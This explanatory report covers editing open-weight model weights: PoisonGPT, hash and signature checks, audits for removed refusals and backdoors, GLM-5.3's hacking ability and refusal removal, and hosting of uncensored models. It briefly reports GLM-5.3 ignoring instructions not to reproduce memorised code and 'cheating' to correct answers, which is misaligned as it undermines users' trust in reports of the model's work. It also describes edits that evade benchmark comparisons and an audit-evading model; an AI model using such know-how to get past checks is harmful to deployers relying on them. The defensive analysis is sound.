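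A larger benchmark supports this account. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems on small networks, with at most 50 runs for each. Astra solved 83 per cent overall. It solved all 448 problems where the supplied weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of 742 (69 per cent) where the answer depended on how the network would treat real data Astra had not seen.

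These limits may not last. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on 30 problems chosen from Astra's weakest tasks. Programs of 2 to 30 lines could solve most cases in several groups of problems where Astra had failed, so a better agent could improve on Astra's results without any new technique.

### What this means for security

So far, agents have added narrow abilities to small models. The EPFL edits work on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and on questions in a particular form. No experiment has shown an agent writing a broad skill, such as programming or research, into a language model. Such skills do not reduce to a short known algorithm, and the results on handwritten digits and real data suggest that current agents would perform poorly without one.

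Within those limits, the work takes fairly little time and hardware. Finished EPFL sessions on multiplication or reasoning took a median of 4.5 hours and between 7 and 34 passes, using one cloud graphics card and a leading agent. The best agents for this are still closed models, whose developers can monitor what customers do with them. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote Breakout networks that scored 19 to 68, while Astra's averaged 457. As with other weight edits, outsiders can make these changes only to open-weight models.

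These results matter most to people who need to know whether a model is unchanged. The combined Qwen model gave the same output as its control on all 15,845 questions from five general tests, and its predictions matched on more than a million tokens of ordinary text, so neither comparison revealed that it had gained long multiplication. A benchmark can only detect changes that affect its questions, and a gated edit may affect none of them. A comparison can also flag a model that nobody has tampered with, because converting a model to another number format changes its predictions.

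Standard measures can miss damage as well. Skianis and Likas checked 16 edits by Gemini 4 Argon and found that accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 13 percentage points. Only two edits noticeably worsened perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Companies that deploy an edited model therefore need to test it on their own tasks. To find out whether a model is the original, they need to compare its files with the original's. This would immediately reveal the EPFL edits, which add new weights and a program file.

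Agents may eventually help inspect suspicious models, but their abilities are limited now. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of pairs of small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword, and did not let it run code. When the poisoned examples appeared throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts. When they appeared only at the end, it was right seven times out of ten, but guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. In a harder test with LoRA add-ons for a larger model, it picked the malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases, but did no better than chance when the bad behaviour depended on a keyword. It never identified a keyword or correctly described what a malicious model would do.

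## PoisonGPT and checking that a model is the original

In 2023 the company Mithril Security created PoisonGPT by altering an open model to give one false answer, then published it under a name resembling the original developer's. Standard tests can easily miss an edit like this, so people who download a model need other ways to check that it is the original. Hashes and signatures from the real developer can show this almost conclusively. When those are missing, tests that look for traces of editing in the weights help, but they are less accurate.

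### One false fact about the Moon

Mithril edited GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, using a published technique for changing single facts (Huynh and Hardouin, *PoisonGPT*). When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong, but it answered other questions normally. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent.

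ToxiGen was unlikely to detect the edit because it does not test knowledge of the Moon landing. Even on a quiz of 1,000 facts that included this one, the model's score would have dropped by only 0.1 percentage points.

Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not mention the false fact. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its rules on deceptive content. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit, and that Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload in advance.

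The demonstration is therefore better evidence that an edited model can pass a benchmark than that a misspelt name fools people. Mithril also had a product to sell, a certificate showing how a model was trained. A Hugging Face spokesperson called Mithril's framing an advertisement but agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue.

### Five checks before loading a model

A deployer can make all of these checks before loading the model. That matters because loading some models also runs code.

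| Check | What it can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher's identity | The account belongs to the developer | Someone may have broken into the account |
| 2. Hash of each file | The files match the publisher's list | The publisher may have listed a bad file |
| 3. Digital signature | The holder of a key or account approved the list | The signer may have approved a bad model, or lost control of the key |
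| 4. Provenance record | The stated base model, data and later changes | The record may be incomplete or false |
| 5. Custom code | What will run when the model loads | A reviewer may overlook something |

Checking the uploader's name would have exposed PoisonGPT. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its real name on Hugging Face, so PoisonGPT was uploaded under a version of the name with one letter missing. Users who follow a link from the developer's own website don't have to spot this kind of misspelling.

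### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one of GPT-J's 6 billion weights would change its file's hash just as completely, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

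The deployer has to get the expected hash from the real publisher, since PoisonGPT's files would have matched any hashes on its own page. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a stored hash can confirm that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file to begin with. If an employee secretly alters a model before the developer publishes it, the hashes will still match.

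A deployer should hash every file, not only the weights. An outdated prompt-formatting file that came with an edited model spoiled one of Fafuła's test runs, and comparing weights would have missed it. Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that hashes also differ for legitimate copies in another format. A company that needs a smaller, quantized version can verify the original, convert it in-house and record the new hashes.

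A digital signature connects the hashes to a signer. The publisher calculates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) has published a format for models that lists the hash of every file and signs the whole list once. If someone swaps a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they update the list to match, the signature is no longer valid.

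Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system whose certificates last about ten minutes. Each certificate ties the signature to an identity, such as an email address or an automated build process. A timestamp or an entry in a public log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how users check a model by entering the identity they expect. A model signed by "EleuterAI" would produce an error if the user entered EleutherAI's real identity, but not if they copied the identity from the fake page.

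Signing systems can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key that made one fixed signature valid for every file. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker with one stolen login token could have used this flaw to sign new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported it on 22 November and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, so users who check signatures need to update their software.

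### Records of how a model was made

A signed provenance record describes where a file came from. For ordinary software, it can name the source code, the exact version and the process that built the release. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how attackers compromised the Ultralytics software project in December 2024. Their first malicious releases went through the project's own release process and carried valid provenance records. A later batch, uploaded with a leaked access token, had none. This difference helped investigators separate the two groups, but checking the records would not have alerted users to the first group.

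A model's record should list its base model, its training data and every later change. This information is hard to confirm for a trained model. Huynh and Hardouin note that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to repeat a training run and get the same weights, even for someone who could afford it. Training-free edits are easier to confirm. If a publisher states which public models it merged and at what strengths, others can repeat the merge and compare the weights, allowing for rounding.

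Companies can also check these records automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that checks a model's bill of materials before admitting the model. The cluster rejected a model with a valid signature because of its licence.

### Code that comes with a model

Some models come with custom code that runs on the user's machine when the model loads. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of this practice. The researchers consider it a critical security concern for sites such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. Harmful code could steal data or take over the server, which is usually worse than a false answer from the model.

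Weight files can hide code too. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some storage formats to run code of their choice. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and their descriptions. Scanners catch some malicious files, but the documentation for *modelvet*, a small checking tool, lists several known ways to get past the scanner that Hugging Face uses. The documentation also notes that the scan results appear on the website, so people who download models with a script never see them. A cautious deployer would therefore read any custom code and first run the model on an isolated machine.

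### Which hosts sign models

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when users upload them, according to OpenSSF. *modelvet* describes signing as "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face, which hosts over two million models.

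Automatic signing could change this quickly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increases their number and better tools improve their quality. But a signature that a host adds to every upload proves less than one from the developer. Nesbitt observes that software registries sign a release uploaded with a stolen token just as they sign a real one.

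### Weights on a running server

A company that verifies a model at download can still be running different weights a month later. Copies of the weights sit in central storage, on each server's disk and in the memory of its processors. Anyone who can write to one of these places can change the model, and anyone who controls the serving program can steer the model's activations without changing the weights. Preventing such changes is a separate task from preventing theft, because a thief only needs to read the files.

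The most useful precaution is to limit who can change the weights. A company can allow only one automated release process to replace them, require a second person to approve each release, and give the serving program read-only access. It can also record every change in a log that the people making the changes cannot edit. Hugging Face offers audit logs, access token management and resource groups for models stored on its platform.

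Google recommends checking a model's signature before every use, including when someone uploads it or selects it for deployment. A check each time the server starts finds altered files but not later changes in memory. An operator can clear those changes by restarting the server from verified files, or look for them by regularly sending the model the same prompts and comparing the numerical outputs with a stored baseline. The baseline has to come from the same hardware and number format, and fixed prompts would still miss a gated edit like the one that added multiplication to Qwen.

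Messenger suggests regularly scanning a running model's activations to check whether an insider has weakened its refusals. The published tests of this scanner used separate downloaded models, so it is unclear how well it would detect a small change on a live server. Customers of a closed model cannot run these file checks themselves and depend on the developer's controls.

### Tracing where a model came from

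A model's outputs and weights can provide evidence of its origin when there is no reliable record. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. The test can miss a relationship if someone has changed the model extensively, and it can wrongly report one if two independent models behave alike.

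Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 176 language models in *Witness Overlap*. It found 146 of 160 true relationships and gave one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely relatives and limits the error rate to a chosen level, here 5 per cent. When two of the 50 candidates were true relatives, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

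Such tests do not show which of two related models came first. To find out, Li and colleagues add a third model from the same family and measure, from each of the two, how similar the directions to the other models are. The one with the lower similarity is probably the parent. Suppose each model had only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and two fine-tuned children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the children are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a similarity of about 0.71. In real families, the similarity averaged 0.02 for parents and 0.55 for children.

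With one additional relative, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Averaging over all available relatives raised this to 99.4 per cent. The method could help expose a seller who presents a fine-tuned model as an original, but Li and colleagues did not test it against someone deliberately disguising the weights.

### Detecting removed refusals

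Messenger's scanner measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71 per cent). Some edits shrink this gap and others rotate the direction between the two groups, which the scanner can detect by comparing the model with a trusted original. One fine-tuned model kept both the gap and the direction but complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests. Messenger concludes that this kind of scan cannot detect such changes.

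Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines a similar measurement with a check of the weights. Directional ablation leaves a recognisable trace there. In the earlier example with formality, it changed the matrix [2, 0; 0, 1] to [1.28, −0.48; −0.96, 0.36]. The difference between them is

[0.72, 0.48; 0.96, 0.64]

The second column is exactly two-thirds of the first, so the whole difference consists of one repeated pattern. More generally, any difference between two matrices can be split into separate patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. Hurtado calculates the share of the strongest one:

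E = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Here E is 1. Two equally strong patterns would give 0.5, and ordinary fine-tuning often spreads its changes over many more patterns. Some harmless edits also have a high E, so the audit needs the activations as well.

The test set contained 57 models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless changes. Given a random model from each group, the audit scores the one without refusals higher 95 per cent of the time. It detected 53 of the 57 when Hurtado set the threshold on the same models. On model families not used to set the threshold, it detected 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the harmless models. Messenger's scanner, given a trusted original, detected 42 per cent and wrongly flagged 20 per cent.

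The false alarms would matter on a large platform. If 20 of 1,000 new uploads had lost their refusals, the audit at these rates would flag 18 of them along with about 108 harmless ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct. Hurtado recommends treating a flag as a reason for review, not rejection.

The audit also needs a genuine original for comparison. When Hurtado supplied an already edited model as the original, both models in the test passed. Platforms therefore need a hash signed by the developer and cannot let the uploader choose the reference. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass the audit while still answering harmful requests, so a determined owner may be able to evade the audit.

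### Recovering an altered fact

For edits like PoisonGPT's, researchers can sometimes recover the false answer from the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited one fact at a time in four models, including GPT-J. They then trained part of each model to name the new answer when given only the edited matrix. For GPT-J, this worked for 97.6 per cent of edits, and for 94.4 per cent when the facts were of a kind not used in training.

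Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits without having the original weights. The editing technique makes the new answer unusually strong, so it tends to dominate the strongest patterns in the edited matrix. Removing the 14 strongest patterns from GPT-J's matrix restored the original next token for 80 per cent of edits, and the false answer remained in only 2.3 per cent. The best restoration rate was 94.5 per cent for GPT2-XL but 62.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Downloading the original again, when it is still available, is therefore more reliable than reversing the edit.

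Youssef and colleagues ran these tests on a matrix they knew they had edited, which is easier than searching an unfamiliar model. As a first step towards finding edits, they removed different numbers of patterns and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same unrelated text. Edited GPT-J models averaged 2.46 and the unedited one 1.37, but in Llama 3 the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that different editing methods share a weakness, because switching off a single selection of weights reversed many kinds of factual edit. If that holds for newer methods too, a defender might not need to know which one an attacker used.

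## GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking ability

GLM-5.3 is a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working attacks on software with little human help. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and edit out its refusals. Carleo and colleagues had shown on small code-writing models that removing refusals helps only where the model already has the skill to do what it refused. GLM-5.3 has that skill in an area where misuse could do serious damage. It is less clear how much editing adds to the danger, because the official version already refused fairly few requests.

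### Two weeks with chosen partners

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA. The outside testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

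*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The researcher was not fully independent, because Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse and colleagues.

Z.ai described three protections: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their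 most capable models for cybersecurity work.

### Size and training

Reports of GLM-5.3's size conflict. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 700 billion parameters and says the model has the same base as its June 2026 predecessor, GLM-5.2. Bansal, in *First Look*, puts GLM-5.2 at 753 billion and reports that Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions 320 billion parameters and the same licence, but that figure is probably for a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash.

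If the full model has 753 billion parameters, its weights take up 753 GB at 8 bits each. That is more than the 640 GB of memory in the eight-processor server that Yang and Armour used. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up about 377 GB and fit. Many companies and criminal groups could afford to rent such a server.

Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training on top of the shared base model. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The hacking ability was therefore at least partly intended, although the word "emergent" in the title of Z.ai's announcement, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", suggests a side effect (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

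### What Anthropic measured

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April because of its hacking ability. Both models can build exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow.

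One of the tests was ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes it in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the published fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The other test used 100 tasks from open-source projects and counted how often the model took full control of the order in which a program runs its instructions. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a post on a personal blog, gives Anthropic's results:

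| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Open-source projects, full control | 4% | 6% |

The first gap is too small to show which model is better. If p is the success rate of both models together, here 0.129, and each model makes n attempts, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410) = 0.023

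or 2.3 percentage points, while the measured difference is 1.5. This treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws means about ten at each.

The second test produced even fewer successes than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, while GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but a few successes alone are weak evidence of that.

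A less formal experiment is more worrying. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Unlike in ExploitBench, nobody told the model where the flaws were. Anthropic reported them to the browser's maintainer. A single session is not enough to establish how often the model would succeed.

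Other evaluators also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular ran the official weights through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

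Irregular also found that memorised code can inflate some test scores. When it hid flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code memorised from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after the researchers had explicitly told it not to. Closed models also use memorised code, so this does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. But a test on familiar code can overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in a company's private software.

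### Why CAISI's numbers look so different

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic did. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent on ExploitBench, against 100 per cent for the best US model. On ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4 per cent.

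These gaps differ so much from Anthropic's near tie partly because the two organisations score exploits differently. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each flaw, from simple steps such as crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CAISI gives credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counts only complete exploits. A model that captured 10 of the 16 flags for every flaw but never finished an exploit would score 62.5 per cent under CAISI's method and zero under Anthropic's.

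CAISI also takes the best of three attempts at each task. If a model succeeds in 12.2 per cent of its attempts, and every task is equally hard for it, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ = 0.32

In practice the increase would be smaller, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

The two organisations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, so the US model with the perfect score in September was presumably a newer one. GLM-5.3's 61.1 per cent is close to Mythos Preview's July score, which fits Anthropic's result, provided CAISI did not change its scoring much between the two reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in the July report.

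Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, give an idea of the price difference. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Vonk points out that Anthropic's post ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that could be sincere and also serve Anthropic's business.

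Anthropic's interest gives little reason to doubt its account of the model's ability. Z.ai's own score on ExploitBench was 54.4 per cent, a little below CAISI's, and Irregular and the Japanese institute also found the model strong. Readers have more reason to be careful with Anthropic's judgement that GLM-5.3 came "without meaningful safeguards", because the comparison favours Anthropic's own products most on safeguards.

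### How much editing adds

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. This may be partly because Claude's refusals are harder to get around, but some of the techniques also require access that Claude's customers do not have. One technique removed the refusals from the model's weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do to Claude.

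After that edit, GLM-5.3 complied in all 50 trials of one test, though the true rate could still be as low as about 94 per cent. On other sets of clearly harmful requests, the edited model refused 2 to 12 per cent, while the original had refused more than 90 per cent. The edited model's score on science questions did not fall. The table shows how the edit's effect depended on the request.

| Kind of request | Official version | Edited version |
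|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, asked directly | Refused over 90% | Refused 2–12% |
| Simulated attack, with a simple bypass | Complied in 64% or 92% of trials | Complied in 100%, no bypass needed |
| Irregular's 13 attack scenarios | Refused none | Not tested |

GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios, so a weight edit would have had no refusals to remove. CAISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. The safety organisation SaferAI also saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

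A rough formula helps to compare the contributions of willingness and ability:

share of harmful tasks completed = share attempted × success rate

A model that succeeds at 12.2 per cent of the tasks it attempts, the rate on ExploitBench, completes 7.8 per cent of all tasks if it attempts 64 per cent of them, 11.2 per cent if it attempts 92 per cent, and 12.2 per cent if it attempts them all. These rates come from different tests, so the results are only illustrative. They suggest that for someone who already knows a way around the refusals, the edit adds less than a moderate improvement in the model's skill would. The training that made GLM-5.3 roughly twice as good at exploits as GLM-5.2 mattered more than the edit.

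The edit helps users more when they ask for something harmful directly and don't know how to get around a refusal. These users don't have to make the edit themselves, because modified copies appeared online within days of the release.

If Z.ai had spent another six months on refusal training and brought GLM-5.3 up to the standard of the best closed models, the official version would have been considerably safer on any service that hosts it. That would have reduced casual misuse, but determined users could still have edited the refusals out. To limit what skilled attackers could do with the weights, Z.ai would have had to train less hacking ability into the model or not publish it. Vonk makes the related point that Z.ai may well have strengthened the model during its two-week delay, and that Anthropic may still be right in the dispute over safeguards that the result offers little protection.

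### What defenders gain

Refusing all exploit development would also hinder defenders. A working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real and urgent, so security teams build them for their own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading US models kept them from helping. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, nobody could refuse or withdraw access to it.

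Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a tool for defence and released it with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes such scanning as a cheaper way for companies to find hidden bugs, since they can run the model on their own hardware. Z.ai and its partners report 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios reports that more than 1,000 of these were "critical and high", while *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* rates the same number as medium to high risk.

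Finding possible flaws is only the first step for a defender. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes, which people sorted through to confirm nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. Better models presumably waste less of their users' time, but each confirmed flaw still needs a fix, and the fix protects only the machines on which someone installs it, so an attacker can concentrate on those that are still vulnerable.

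Commentators disagree about how to respond. Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing government and private systems. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe is more worried about what criminal groups can do with models they run privately, such as directing teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with these models. Lawfare's advice about defences is sound whether or not the spread of these models can be stopped. It is less convincing as a reason to give up on slowing the spread, because stronger defences take time to build.

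### Observed harm

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in October 2026 that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This counts against the more alarming forecasts from August. If the model had made major attacks easy for many people, some of those people would probably have been careless enough to get caught.

How much it counts depends on the chance that an attack would be traced to the model. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that a serious attack with GLM-5.3 had or had not taken place by October. If investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model 80 per cent of the time, hearing of no case should lower that estimate from 50 per cent to

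(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If they would trace it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 44 per cent.

The lower figure seems more realistic for a model that people run on their own machines. Anthropic has been able to publish reports on criminals and spies who misused Claude, because their requests went through its service. Z.ai can't see the requests sent to a privately run copy of its model. A victim may find the attacker's tools without learning which model wrote them. Lambert was also writing less than ten weeks after the weights came out, and victims can take longer than that to notice a break-in.

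Investigators can sometimes attribute an attack to AI tools, at least in general terms. In August, the security company Dream linked open-source AI agents to an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack shows that attackers were already trying out tools of this kind, but it isn't evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced that same week and the public could not yet download.

### How long a closed model's lead lasts

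When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders have some time to prepare before an open-weight model has it too. Evaluators estimate this time by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a given open one and comparing their release dates. AISI published its estimate in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 was released. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes GLM-5.3.

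| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined measure | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's individual tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, on these tasks at every level of difficulty. The simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

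AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all models would probably do worse against a well-defended company. AISI also did little to get the open models to perform at their best, which may make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

The lag has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in tests of models from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher, but it comes from a different set of tests, so it does not contradict this trend. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in most other work.

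A lag of four to seven months is short for organisations that replace their software once a year or less. If the lag stays the same, the hacking abilities that closed models first showed in November 2026 will appear in open-weight models between March and June 2027. Z.ai's two-week delay gave organisations 7 to 11 per cent more time to prepare, which is useful to a team about to release a fix but little help to one that hasn't started.

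In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

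## Hosting, selling and regulating modified models

People who want a model without refusals can now download an edited copy, get one from a private archive, or pay a company to run one for them, instead of editing one themselves. Hugging Face, the largest host, bans models designed for attacks but leaves most edited models online. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply to companies that train large models. They rarely apply to people who edit models, because an edit takes so little computation.

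### Counting modified models

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their refusals removed. That is about 0.3 per cent of the two million or more models on the site. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* had reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two counts may not cover the same labels, so comparing them reveals little about growth from May to July. Labelling differences alone cannot explain the tenfold rise since 2024.

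Both figures are rough. Uploaders choose the labels, so a count misses edited models with ordinary names and can include the same model several times if people upload it in several compressed formats. Testing the models directly would take too long, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime. Hugging Face had 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one after another would take more than 13 years.

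Better software explains much of the growth in modified models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. That is true for small models, but GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking ability, still needs a server.

Some copies no longer depend on Hugging Face. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026) describes a members-only archive of open-weight models, which members keep on their own machines and share directly. On 30 November 2026 its catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, including 23 models without refusals. The average entry is about 28 GB, the size of a 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

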